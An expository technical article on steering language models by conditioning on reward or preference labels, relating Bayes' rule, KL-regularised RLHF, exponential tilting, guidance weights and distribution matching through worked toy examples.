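# Steering language models by conditioning on a reward or preference label

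## What it means to ask a language model for highly rated text

Conditioning on a reward or preference label steers a language model by training it on text labeled by quality. People, a rule or another model assign the labels, the language model learns how the labels relate to the text, and a user then asks for text with a good label. Reweighting during decoding has the same aim, but it leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its word choices as it writes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became widely known through ChatGPT, changes the model itself.

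A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words: given the tokens so far, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these along a response *y* to a prompt *x* gives the probability of the whole response,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

To generate a response, the software repeatedly draws a token from the model's predictions and appends it to the text. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, rather than a single response. The distribution before any steering is called the base distribution.

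A language model learns those probabilities by imitating text, most of it from the internet. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) notes that such text includes insults and falsehoods that people would rather a model did not reproduce. Even harmless imitation can be unhelpful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was trained only to imitate text. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name and then continued with executive orders and calendar trivia, as a scraped web page might.

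Conditioning a distribution on a fact means keeping only the cases in which the fact holds and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a customer writes, "Third time of asking. Can nobody there read?", and the model can produce only two replies. "Learn some manners first" has probability 0.8, and "Sorry about the wait, I'm on it now" has 0.2. A thousand samples then contain about 800 retorts and 200 apologies. Strict raters mark 30% of the apologies as good, which makes 60, and 5% of the retorts, which makes 40. Of the 100 replies marked good, 60 are apologies, so conditioning on the mark raises the probability of the apology from 0.2 to 0.6. Conditioning changes how often each reply comes up but doesn't improve the replies themselves.

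### Rewards, preference labels and control tokens

A reward is a number that scores how good a response is. Sometimes a rule can supply it, such as whether a program passes its tests. For qualities no rule can measure, such as courtesy, developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts the score people would give. They usually train it on people's comparisons of responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so they asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations instead.

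The standard way to turn choices between two responses into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Two replies with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-reward reply a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every reply to the rude message would not change any prediction. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, advises against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Someone therefore has to choose a cut-off for a label such as "high".

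The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that raters who prefer A to B and B to C should tend to prefer A to C. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), real preferences violate both this assumption and the assumption that only reward gaps matter. The judgements are also noisy. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, compared with 25% by chance, and they agreed with their hired labellers on only 38% of choices about positive sentiment. A reward model trained on such data averages over people with somewhat different preferences.

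A preference label records the same judgement as a reward, but more coarsely. It can be the word "good", a star rating, or a written critique attached to the text. A label placed before the text as a token is called a control token. Conditional training is ordinary next-token training on text labelled this way.

### KL divergence and RLHF

Any method that favours high rewards pulls the model away from its base distribution, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of its steered probability divided by its base probability, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the steered probability. With the apology at 0.6 instead of 0.2 and the retort at 0.4 instead of 0.8, the sum is

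$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} \approx 0.38.$$

A value of zero would mean that the two distributions were identical. The divergence depends on the order in which they are compared, and measuring from the base distribution to the steered one gives about 0.33. If the steered model never produces the retort, its divergence from the base distribution is ln 5, about 1.61, but the reverse divergence is infinite because the base distribution still gives the retort a nonzero probability.

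Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward model. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original, where β is a number they choose. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on, and partly because their labellers judged only style, so coherence had to come from the base model. Labellers preferred continuations from a model tuned with 5,000 comparisons to the original's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. In Lambert's account, RLHF now comes between training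 on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and it mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

### One rude message, three ways to use the reward

Suppose a company wants apologies rather than retorts, and has the raters' marks from the example above.

The model can train on labelled text, in which each past reply follows a control token, "good" or "bad". When the angry customer writes in, the software places "good" ahead of the reply. If the model has learned the labelled data accurately, it produces the apology with probability 0.6, the same as in the count. By Bayes' rule, this is the apology's base probability multiplied by its chance of earning the label "good", then rescaled. The retorts stay in the training data, and the model can still readily produce them when given the token "bad".

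Another method leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model writes. Before the first word, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.2 and "Learn" 0.8. A separate scorer estimates a prefix value for each opening, which is the expected score of the finished reply. Here, that is a 30% chance of a good mark after "Sorry" and 5% after "Learn". Multiplying each word's probability by its prefix value gives 0.06 and 0.04, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives new probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The scorer has to predict the score accurately before the reply is written, and the software has to run it again at every token.

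The company can also fine-tune the weights by KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The model samples replies, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The KL penalty applies to each reply separately. With β at 1, once the apology's probability has tripled from 0.2 to 0.6, its reward falls by ln 3, or 1.10. The retort's probability has halved, so its reward rises by 0.69. The average penalty over the replies the model now gives is the 0.38 calculated earlier. The final probabilities depend on β and on the gap between the two rewards. After training, the model needs no label or reward model, but changing the strength of the steering generally requires retraining.

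Korbak argues that all such work can be seen as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence, and that there are many ways to condition on this evidence. In the toy case, the sums can be computed exactly because there are only two replies and the numbers are exact. A real model has too many possible replies for this, so each method approximates the sums differently.

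### From control codes to requested returns

Labels of this kind predate today's chatbots. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text, and began every training sequence with a control code such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. The model continued the opening "A knife" with a scream and a weeping spider under the Horror code, and with a satisfied customer's review of a kitchen tool under the Reviews code. Ratings served as a second code. The model wrote praise for a hair product after a rating of 5.0, and a complaint about a waste of money after a rating of 1.0.

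These are single illustrative samples, not measurements, but they show an advantage and a drawback of the method. Keskar and colleagues needed no raters because the codes came from structure already present in the data. For the same reason, a label means what it meant in that data, even if the user reads it differently. A rating of 5.0 records that the buyer liked the product, so a user who conditions on it is requesting a pleased review, which may be badly written.

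Researchers in reinforcement learning proposed a similar idea in the same year. Conventional methods predict how much reward each action will bring and favour the actions with high predictions. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed making the reward an input instead. The agent receives a command to obtain a given amount of reward within a given time, and outputs an action. It trains on its own past behaviour, relabelled with the reward it earned, because whatever it did over some period is a correct demonstration of how to earn that reward in that time. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) similarly argued in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that mediocre behaviour is optimal supervision for an agent whose target is a mediocre reward.

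In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) wrote this as a conditional probability. It is the share of past stretches starting with action *a*, among all those that began in a given state and earned the requested reward in the requested time. This is the same kind of count as the 60 apologies among 100 good replies. A neural network estimates this share for the many combinations that never occurred. Srivastava and colleagues noted that an agent trained this way learns to follow commands and does not formally maximise its expected reward, so somebody must choose commands worth following. Schmidhuber also described commands for *more than* a given reward, which is closer to what "good" usually means as a label on text.

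*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied reward conditioning to the transformer, the architecture that language models use. The network reads a sequence of desired future rewards, states and actions, and predicts the next action. After each step, the software reduces the desired reward by the amount just earned. A reply to a customer, by contrast, gets one score at the end, so its label stays fixed throughout. Trained on 1% of a standard Atari dataset, the method was competitive with CQL, a strong conventional algorithm, in three of four games. In the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15 to CQL's 104, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

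To test whether such a model merely imitates the best part of its data, Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with plain imitators trained on only the highest-scoring fraction. On robot-locomotion and reaching tasks with plentiful data, imitating the top 10% did just as well, averaging 56.7 against Decision Transformer's 56.1. On Atari, where data were scarce, the same filter left too little to learn from, and in Breakout it scored 28.5 against 267.5. Labels seem to help when discarding the bad examples would leave too little data. Decision Transformer could also sometimes exceed its data. In the game Seaquest, requests for more than the best recorded score produced higher scores than any in the dataset, although the average there was only 2.5 on the same scale, so the extrapolation began from very poor play.

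The transformer may matter less than the choice of condition. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) matched the transformer's results with a simple two-layer network. It also found that the choice between conditioning on a goal and conditioning on a reward could make a large difference, depending on the task. Performance was comparatively weak when the training data came from random behaviour.

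### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A mathematical derivation gives the distribution a method would reach with perfect learning, and it holds for every model that meets its assumptions, but it cannot show that training reaches that distribution. Ziegler and colleagues could check whether training did in one experiment because they replaced the human judges with a sentiment classifier, which let them calculate the best reward available at each KL divergence. That calculation isn't possible with human judges.

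Training experiments show whether a network learns the label from a finite amount of data, and whether labelling works better than a simpler use of the same ratings, such as the filtering that Chen and colleagues tried. The results of these experiments are specific to the models and datasets used. Decoding experiments hold the weights fixed, so any change in the output comes from the scoring and sampling procedure, but they don't show what the network could have learned from the same scores.

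The only direct way to rank steering methods is to test them all with the same prompts and judges, and such tests are easy to get wrong. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which introduced an early method of steering during decoding, used CTRL as a comparison, with high and low review ratings standing in for positive and negative sentiment. The comparison used 15 CTRL texts for each sentiment, and CTRL had no matching control code for two of the seven topics. The choice of judges can also mislead. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labellers who trained it, since the model may score highly only because it has learned those labellers' quirks.

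## Why asking for a good label reweights the base distribution

The count of 60 apologies among 100 good replies was a small case of Bayes' rule, which converts the chance that a given response earns a label into the chance that a labelled response is that one. The general version takes one step. The probability that the base model writes *y* in answer to the prompt *x*, and that raters then mark it good, is $p(y \mid x)\,p(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. Taking the two events in the other order gives $p(\text{good} \mid x)\,p(y \mid x,\text{good})$. Both expressions are the probability of the same pair of events, so

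$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)}.$$

The first factor on top is the base distribution. A response that the base model never writes keeps a probability of zero, however much raters would have liked it. The second factor is the chance that this particular response earns the label, and it depends entirely on the raters or the rule. The denominator is the share of all the base model's responses that earn it,

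$$p(\text{good} \mid x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x, y).$$

This share is the same for every response, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one without changing their ratios. It also limits how much conditioning on the label can raise a response's probability. The increase is at most a factor of 1/*p*(good | *x*), which is reached when a response always earns the label. In the customer example, where 10% of replies earned the label, the limit was a tenfold increase. If the raters had approved of 90% of replies, the limit would have been a factor of about 1.11.

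The rest of the derivations use a slightly larger example. Suppose the model can give four responses, A, B, C and D, with base probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. The mean reward is 0.75. Raters always label D as good, and each step down in reward divides the chance of that label by *e*, about 2.72, so C gets it 37% of the time, B 14% and A 5%. Among a thousand samples, about 171 get the label: 25 As, 41 Bs, 55 Cs and 50 Ds. Dividing the unrounded counts by their total gives the conditioned distribution, which is 0.146 for A, 0.238 for B, 0.323 for C and 0.293 for D. A has dropped from half of all responses to about a seventh, and D has become almost six times as common.

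Exact conditioning can't make the label rarer. Write *g* for *p*(good | *x*, *y*), and take averages over the base distribution. After conditioning, the chance of earning the label is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}{\mathbb{E}[g]} = \mathbb{E}[g] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathbb{E}[g]},$$

and a variance is never negative. In the example the chance rises from 17% to 45%. The gain depends on how much the responses differ in their chance of earning the label, and it can be tiny. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the case of two options that a model picks equally often, one succeeding 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. Conditioning on success shifts the choice to 49.5 against 50.5, which lifts the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always picking the better option would have reached 50.5%. Russo's conclusion is that exact conditioning is a cautious method, whose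 typical failure is to leave the model almost as it was.

### What a network learns from labelled samples

Sampling from this distribution directly is awkward, because the raters' verdict exists only once the response is complete and so cannot guide the writing word by word. Conditional training on labelled samples from the base model gets around this. If a network *q* predicts the response from the prompt and the label *c*, its average loss for a given prompt is

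$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, c)\big] = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x,c)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x,c)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x,c)\big)\Big].$$

The term *H* is the entropy of the true conditional distribution. It is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, so training cannot change it. The KL divergence is zero only when *q* matches the Bayes posterior, so that posterior is the optimum of ordinary maximum-likelihood training on labelled samples. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives this for labels that are whole written critiques, and the same algebra covers a one-word label.

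The result holds only for labels that occur in the data. Where *p*(*c* | *x*) is zero, the corresponding term drops out of the sum, so the loss does not constrain what the network outputs for that label. When the requested score is higher than any in the training set, as Chen and colleagues tried in Seaquest, the output depends on how the network extrapolates, which Bayes' rule does not determine.

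The derivation also assumed that the base model wrote the samples. If the samples are text that people wrote on the internet, the prior in the formula is the distribution of that text, and conditioning on the label reweights that distribution instead. This applies when developers add labels during pretraining, since no separate base model exists at that stage.

An alternative to labelling is filtering, which discards every sample without the "good" label and trains on the rest. Russo shows that this has the same optimum, because the posterior for "good" minimises next-token loss on successful samples. With unlimited data and a perfect network, labelling and filtering would therefore produce the same responses to a request for "good". The gap between them in Chen and colleagues' Atari experiments must come from limited data or imperfect learning, which the theory leaves out.

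Bayes' rule applies at each token too:

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \text{good}) = p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\frac{p(\text{good} \mid x, y_{\le t})}{p(\text{good} \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The fraction is the prefix value after the token divided by the prefix value before it. A token that leaves the prefix value unchanged keeps its base probability, and one that doubles the prefix value becomes twice as probable. Multiplying the fractions over the whole response cancels each numerator with the next denominator and leaves *p*(good | *x*, *y*)/*p*(good | *x*), the factor in the original formula.

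This procedure suits text better than many other tasks because nothing random happens after the model chooses a token; the software just appends it. Copying the choices in successful responses therefore reproduces the distribution of those responses. In a dice game, a player who copies the moves from winning games doesn't also get the lucky rolls. Russo uses this property of text to bound the effect of imperfect training. If the network's loss on successful responses exceeds the minimum by Δ, its success rate differs from that of the exact posterior by at most √(Δ/2). An excess of 0.02 allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. But the loss adds up over tokens, so a 500-token response reaches 0.02 with an average excess of only 0.00004 per token. As responses get longer, the guarantee soon becomes too loose to be much use.

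### Thresholds, graded labels and exact scores

So far we have treated the raters' rule as an arbitrary function. How conditioning changes the base distribution depends on the shape of that function, and we can turn a reward into a label in several ways.

The simplest label is a threshold, which every response with a reward of at least some cut-off receives and no other response does. With a cut-off of 2, the probabilities of A and B fall to 0, those of C and D rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the mean reward is 2.25. C is still three times as likely as D, because a threshold ignores differences in reward above the cut-off. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. The filter should equal 1 for a response without a curse and 0 for a response with one, but the paper swaps these values,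 which would produce a chatbot that always curses.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the result of a threshold the filtered model and shows that it is the closest distribution to the base among all those that produce only acceptable responses. To see why, take any distribution *q* that gives only acceptable responses, and write *p*₊ for the filtered model. Since *p*₊ is just the base distribution divided by *p*(good | *x*) on those responses,

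$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{+}) + \log\frac{1}{p(\text{good} \mid x)},$$

and the first term on the right is smallest, at zero, when *q* is the filtered model itself. The second term is then the whole distance. For the cut-off of 2, which a fifth of responses meet, it is ln 5, or 1.61 nats (the unit for KL divergences in natural logarithms). A standard that one response in a thousand meets costs 6.9 nats.

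A graded label gives better responses a higher chance of the label without cutting anything off. The raters who always approved of D and were *e* times less likely to approve at each step down followed the rule *p*(good | *x*, *y*) = exp(*r* − 3). More generally, let

$$p(\text{good} \mid x, y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible reward. Subtracting it keeps the probability at or below 1, and because the same constant appears in the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule, it cancels. Korbak and colleagues handle this by assuming that rewards are never positive. If rewards had no upper limit, no constant would be large enough and the label could not exist. What is left after the cancellation is exponential tilting:

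$$p_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With β at 1, *Z* is 3.43 and the four probabilities are the ones from the count, 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293, with a mean reward of 1.76 and a KL divergence of 0.53 from the base. Doubling β to 2 weakens the steering, lowering D's probability to 0.138 and the mean reward to 1.22. As β grows further, the distribution approaches the base, and as β shrinks towards zero, almost all the probability moves to D. A threshold at 2 never has this effect, because C keeps most of the probability. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also calls this the tilted distribution, but its β multiplies the reward, so a larger value there means stronger steering.

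The exponential relationship between reward and the chance of a good label is an assumption, and human raters have no particular reason to follow it. Suppose they mark a response as good when they prefer it to a fixed reference answer whose reward is 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, responses A to D then receive the label with probabilities 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, and conditioning on it gives them probabilities 0.190, 0.287, 0.323 and 0.200. The Bradley–Terry curve is nearly exponential for responses far below the reference and flattens as they approach it, so this label separates bad from mediocre more sharply than good from excellent. Russo considers another rule, in which the chance of the label equals a reward between 0 and 1. Maximising how often the label occurs is then the same as maximising average reward. If the example's rewards are divided by 3 to fit this range, conditioning on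 the label gives A probability 0, B and C 0.4 each, and D 0.2, for a mean reward of 1.8 on the original scale.

All these rules raise the mean reward for the same reason. Multiplying the base distribution by a weight *f* and rescaling changes the mean reward by Cov(*f*, *r*)/𝔼[*f*], and this covariance cannot be negative if *f* never falls as the reward rises. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for sequences of actions in control tasks.

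Asking for an exact score breaks that condition. If the label is the reward itself and the user asks for 2, the weight is 1 for C and 0 for everything else, so C gets probability 1. D, the better response, falls from 0.05 to zero. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine (2026) identify this effect as a weakness of requesting a fixed value. When rewards vary continuously, any one exact value has probability zero, so the formula needs densities instead of probabilities. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) write it as the base policy multiplied by the density of the requested return after a given action, divided by the overall density of that return. They note that the expression is undefined where the overall density is zero. In the example here, the same problem arises if the user asks for 2.5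 or 4, because no response earns either reward.

### Why KL-regularised RL has the tilted distribution as its optimum

The tilted distribution came from a particular kind of label. It is also the solution to a problem that mentions no labels. KL-regularised RL looks for the distribution *q* that maximises

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

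Writing the reward as β log exp(*r*/β) lets it join the logarithm inside the KL divergence:

$$J(q) = -\beta \sum_{y} q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is the tilted distribution before rescaling, *Z* times *p*<sub>β</sub>. Since *Z* is the same for every response, its logarithm comes out of the sum:

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\beta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

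The first term does not depend on *q*. The second is a penalty for differing from *p*<sub>β</sub>, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*<sub>β</sub>. So the tilted distribution is the unique optimum, and its score is β log *Z*.

With β at 1, the four-response example gives ln 3.43, or 1.23. The table compares this with the distributions that other labels produce.

| Meaning of the label | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from base | Reward minus KL |
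|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label (base) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Good with probability exp(*r* − 3) | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 | 1.23 |
| Reward of at least 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 2.25 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Reward of exactly 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Reward of exactly 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Always answering D would score highest on reward alone, but its score is almost zero after the penalty is subtracted. Korbak and colleagues call the outcome without the penalty distribution collapse, and they stress that it does not depend on a faulty reward. Even if D is the best response, a model that can write only D has lost the variety and the uncertainty estimates that made it a language model.

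The proof also implies that no other distribution gets a higher mean reward than the tilted one at the same KL divergence, since it would then have a higher *J*. The threshold gives a mean reward of 2.25 at a KL divergence of 1.61 nats. Tilting with β at ½ gives a mean of 2.55 at only slightly more divergence, 1.65 nats, because it favours D over C while the threshold treats them alike. A developer who cares about every point of reward should prefer the tilt. If the response only needs to be acceptable, the threshold guarantees that with the smallest possible KL divergence.

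The correspondence also holds in the other direction. For any label, if the reward is log *p*(good | *x*, *y*) and β is 1, then exp(*r*/β) equals *p*(good | *x*, *y*), *Z* equals *p*(good | *x*), and the tilted distribution is the Bayes posterior. Conditioning on a label therefore gives the optimum of KL-regularised RL with the label's log-probability as the reward. Luo and colleagues use this result to justify asking a model for favourable feedback. In the example, the rewards are −3, −2, −1 and 0, and the maximum of the KL-regularised objective is ln 0.171, or −1.77, the logarithm of the share of base responses that earn the label.

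The logarithm matters because rewarding the model with the probability of the label itself, with no KL penalty, would move all the probability to D. For a threshold label, the log reward is 0 for acceptable responses and minus infinity for the others, so any chance of an unacceptable response makes the expected reward minus infinity. Luo and colleagues point out that in this case the posterior also maximises a plain reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, with no KL penalty. Dymetman's analysis shows that every other distribution over correct responses does too, including one that always gives the same answer. Adding a KL penalty makes the optimum unique. If C and D earn 1 and A and B earn 0, the tilted distribution gives an acceptable response 40% of the time when β is 1, 93% when it is 0.25 and 99.98% when it is 0.1, and C stays three times as likely as D. As β goes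 to zero, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model.

Korbak and colleagues argue that Bayesian inference describes this kind of fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning does. They also conclude from the equivalence that choosing a target distribution and choosing how to approximate it are separate decisions. A model can go wrong because the label fails to capture what people want, or because training or decoding doesn't closely approximate the distribution that the label defines, and these problems need different fixes.

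### Strengthening a label with a guidance weight

A trained label comes with a fixed strength. "Good" shifts the distribution by as much as the raters' habits imply, and if they were generous that may be very little. A guidance weight *w* adjusts the strength at generation time by raising the label's probability to a power:

$$p_w(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{w}.$$

This seems to call for a classifier that estimates *p*(good | *x*, *y*), but Bayes' rule removes the need for one. Rearranged, it gives *p*(good | *x*, *y*) as *p*(*y* | *x*, good)/*p*(*y* | *x*), times a constant. Substituting that ratio,

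$$p_w(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{good})^{w}}{p(y \mid x)^{w-1}},$$

which involves only the model's predictions with the label and without it. Researchers developed the technique for image generation under the name classifier-free guidance. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, brought it to language models, with the user's prompt in place of a quality label. A weight of 0 returns the base distribution and a weight of 1 is ordinary conditioning. Anything above 1 exaggerates the difference that the label makes. The price is a second prediction for each token, which nearly doubles the computation. A single network can supply both predictions if it sometimes trains without the label, and Frans and colleagues blank it out for a random 10% of examples.

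For the four responses with *p*(good | *x*, *y*) = exp(*r* − 3) and *w* = 2, squaring D's conditioned probability and dividing by its base probability gives 0.293²/0.05, or 1.72. The same calculation for A gives 0.146²/0.5, or 0.04. Rescaling the four values to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.016, 0.071, 0.264 and 0.649 for A, B, C and D. Tilting the base distribution with β = ½ gives the same result, because squaring exp(*r* − 3) doubles the exponent. In general, a weight of *w* changes β to β/*w*, so a user can adjust the tilt at generation time, whereas reinforcement learning fixes it during training.

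The weight does not have this effect when a threshold determines the label, because *p*(good | *x*, *y*) is then 0 or 1, and raising either to a positive power leaves it unchanged. Frans and colleagues point this out for their own method, which labels an action as good if it is at least as good as average. They still found that changing the weight could improve performance in their control tasks, presumably because a trained network only approximates the exact probabilities that the theory describes.

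Suppose the label is a numerical score equal to the true reward *r* plus normally distributed error. Zhou and Levine show that a larger weight then concentrates the output more tightly around the requested score and penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. To avoid this, they compare the model's predictions under two requested scores. If the error has a variance of 1, the probability of a recorded score of 3 divided by the probability of a recorded score of 2 is exp(*r* − 2.5), because the squared terms cancel. Multiplying the base distribution by the ratio of the model's predictions under requests for 3 and 2 therefore gives exactly the tilt with β at 1. Zhou and Levine tested this method on control tasks. It works only if the network has learned how the two scores differ.

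This analysis concerns whole responses, but software applies guidance one token at a time. By the token formula above, the two agree when *w* is 1, but they generally differ at other weights. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) observes that it is unclear how to sample tokens from *p*<sub>*w*</sub>, because it needs rescaling over whole responses. Sanchez and colleagues treat the token-by-token version as proportional to the whole-response one, which overlooks the separate rescaling at each token.

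Token-by-token guidance can give very different results from the formula for whole responses. Suppose A and D begin with the same word, and B and C with another. The first opening leads to A ten times out of eleven, so its average chance of the label is 14%, against 21% for the second. Token-by-token guidance squares these averages and gives the first opening a probability of 0.33. The correct calculation squares each response's own chance before averaging, so D's certainty of getting the label counts fully and the first opening gets 0.67. Under token-by-token guidance, the final probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.008, 0.142, 0.525 and 0.325, so D comes up half as often as it would under the formula for whole responses.

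## Whether reinforcement learning reaches the same distribution

KL-regularised RL would reach the tilted distribution if training were perfect. Korbak and colleagues prefer to describe such fine-tuning as Bayesian inference. They argue that maximising reward alone makes a model degenerate, while moving it towards a chosen target distribution works well even without reinforcement learning. They therefore credit the success of RLHF to its KL term.

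### Maximising reward alone

Better exploration wouldn't prevent the distribution collapse described earlier, in which the best response gets all the probability. Even a training run that sampled every possible text equally often would have the same optimum. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments in translation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied. They acknowledge that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one, but reply in part that the most probable output is often poor.

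Developers now often omit the KL penalty on purpose. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes pure reward maximisation, with β at zero, as a common way to train models on tasks whose answers software can check. These models can still give more than one answer to a question, probably because training starts from the base model and stops long before the optimum. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty produced no more true reward than stopping training at the same KL divergence. Stopping early therefore seems to act as a penalty. The argument from collapse is sound about the optimum, but it doesn't necessarily apply to a short training run.

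### Forward and reverse KL

KL-regularised RL involves two divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty compares the tuned model with the base distribution. Rearranging the objective, as in the proof of the tilted optimum, produces another divergence, which compares the tuned model *q* with the target *p*\*. Training can minimise that one in either direction:

$$\text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p^*(y)}\right], \qquad \text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\left[\log \frac{p^*(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

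RL minimises the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own responses, so it is large when the model often writes responses that are rare in the target distribution. Training on labelled samples minimises the forward KL, because the samples come from the target. The forward KL averages over the target, so it is large when the model seldom writes responses that are common there.

The direction of the KL divergence matters only when the fit is imperfect, because both directions are zero only at a perfect fit. Suppose half of the replies in the target are around 40 words long and half around 100, with a standard deviation of 10 words in each group, and suppose the model can produce only a single bell curve of lengths. Minimising the forward KL matches the target's overall mean of 70 words and standard deviation of about 32. A quarter of the model's replies then have 60 to 80 words, compared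 with 2% in the target. Minimising the reverse KL places the curve over one group, so every reply has a plausible length but the other half of the target is missing.

The usual explanation of why RL reduces variety, given above, assumes that the model is too simple to match the target. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fitted a two-peaked target with a bell curve and then with a model that had a separate probability for every outcome. The bell curve behaved as described above, but the more flexible model recovered both peaks whichever direction of the KL divergence they minimised. A large language model is closer to the flexible model, although training cannot adjust the probability of each response separately.

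### Distributional control against reward maximisation

Minimising the forward KL normally requires samples from the target, which nobody can draw directly. Generation with distributional control (GDC), which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses weighted samples instead. The developer chooses some features of a text and how often each should occur, for example that half of all biographies should mention a woman. The software then looks for the distribution closest to the base model that has those frequencies, which takes the form

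$$p^*(y) \propto p(y)\, \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(y)\Big).$$

Here φ<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the text has feature *i* and 0 otherwise, and the software adjusts λ<sub>*i*</sub> until the feature appears at the target frequency. During training, each sample the model writes is weighted by its target probability divided by its current probability. A good text that the model rarely writes therefore has a large influence when it does appear.

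Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, say that reward maximisation cannot express a requirement such as "half of the biographies should mention a woman", because it scores one text at a time. This is true only without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the optimum is an exponential tilting of the base model, and the formula above is the case where β is 1 and the weighted features are the reward. If 20% of the base model's biographies mention a woman, a reward of ln 4 for each one that does would move the optimum to exactly half. GDC provides a way to find that reward, and it approaches the target by minimising the forward KL.

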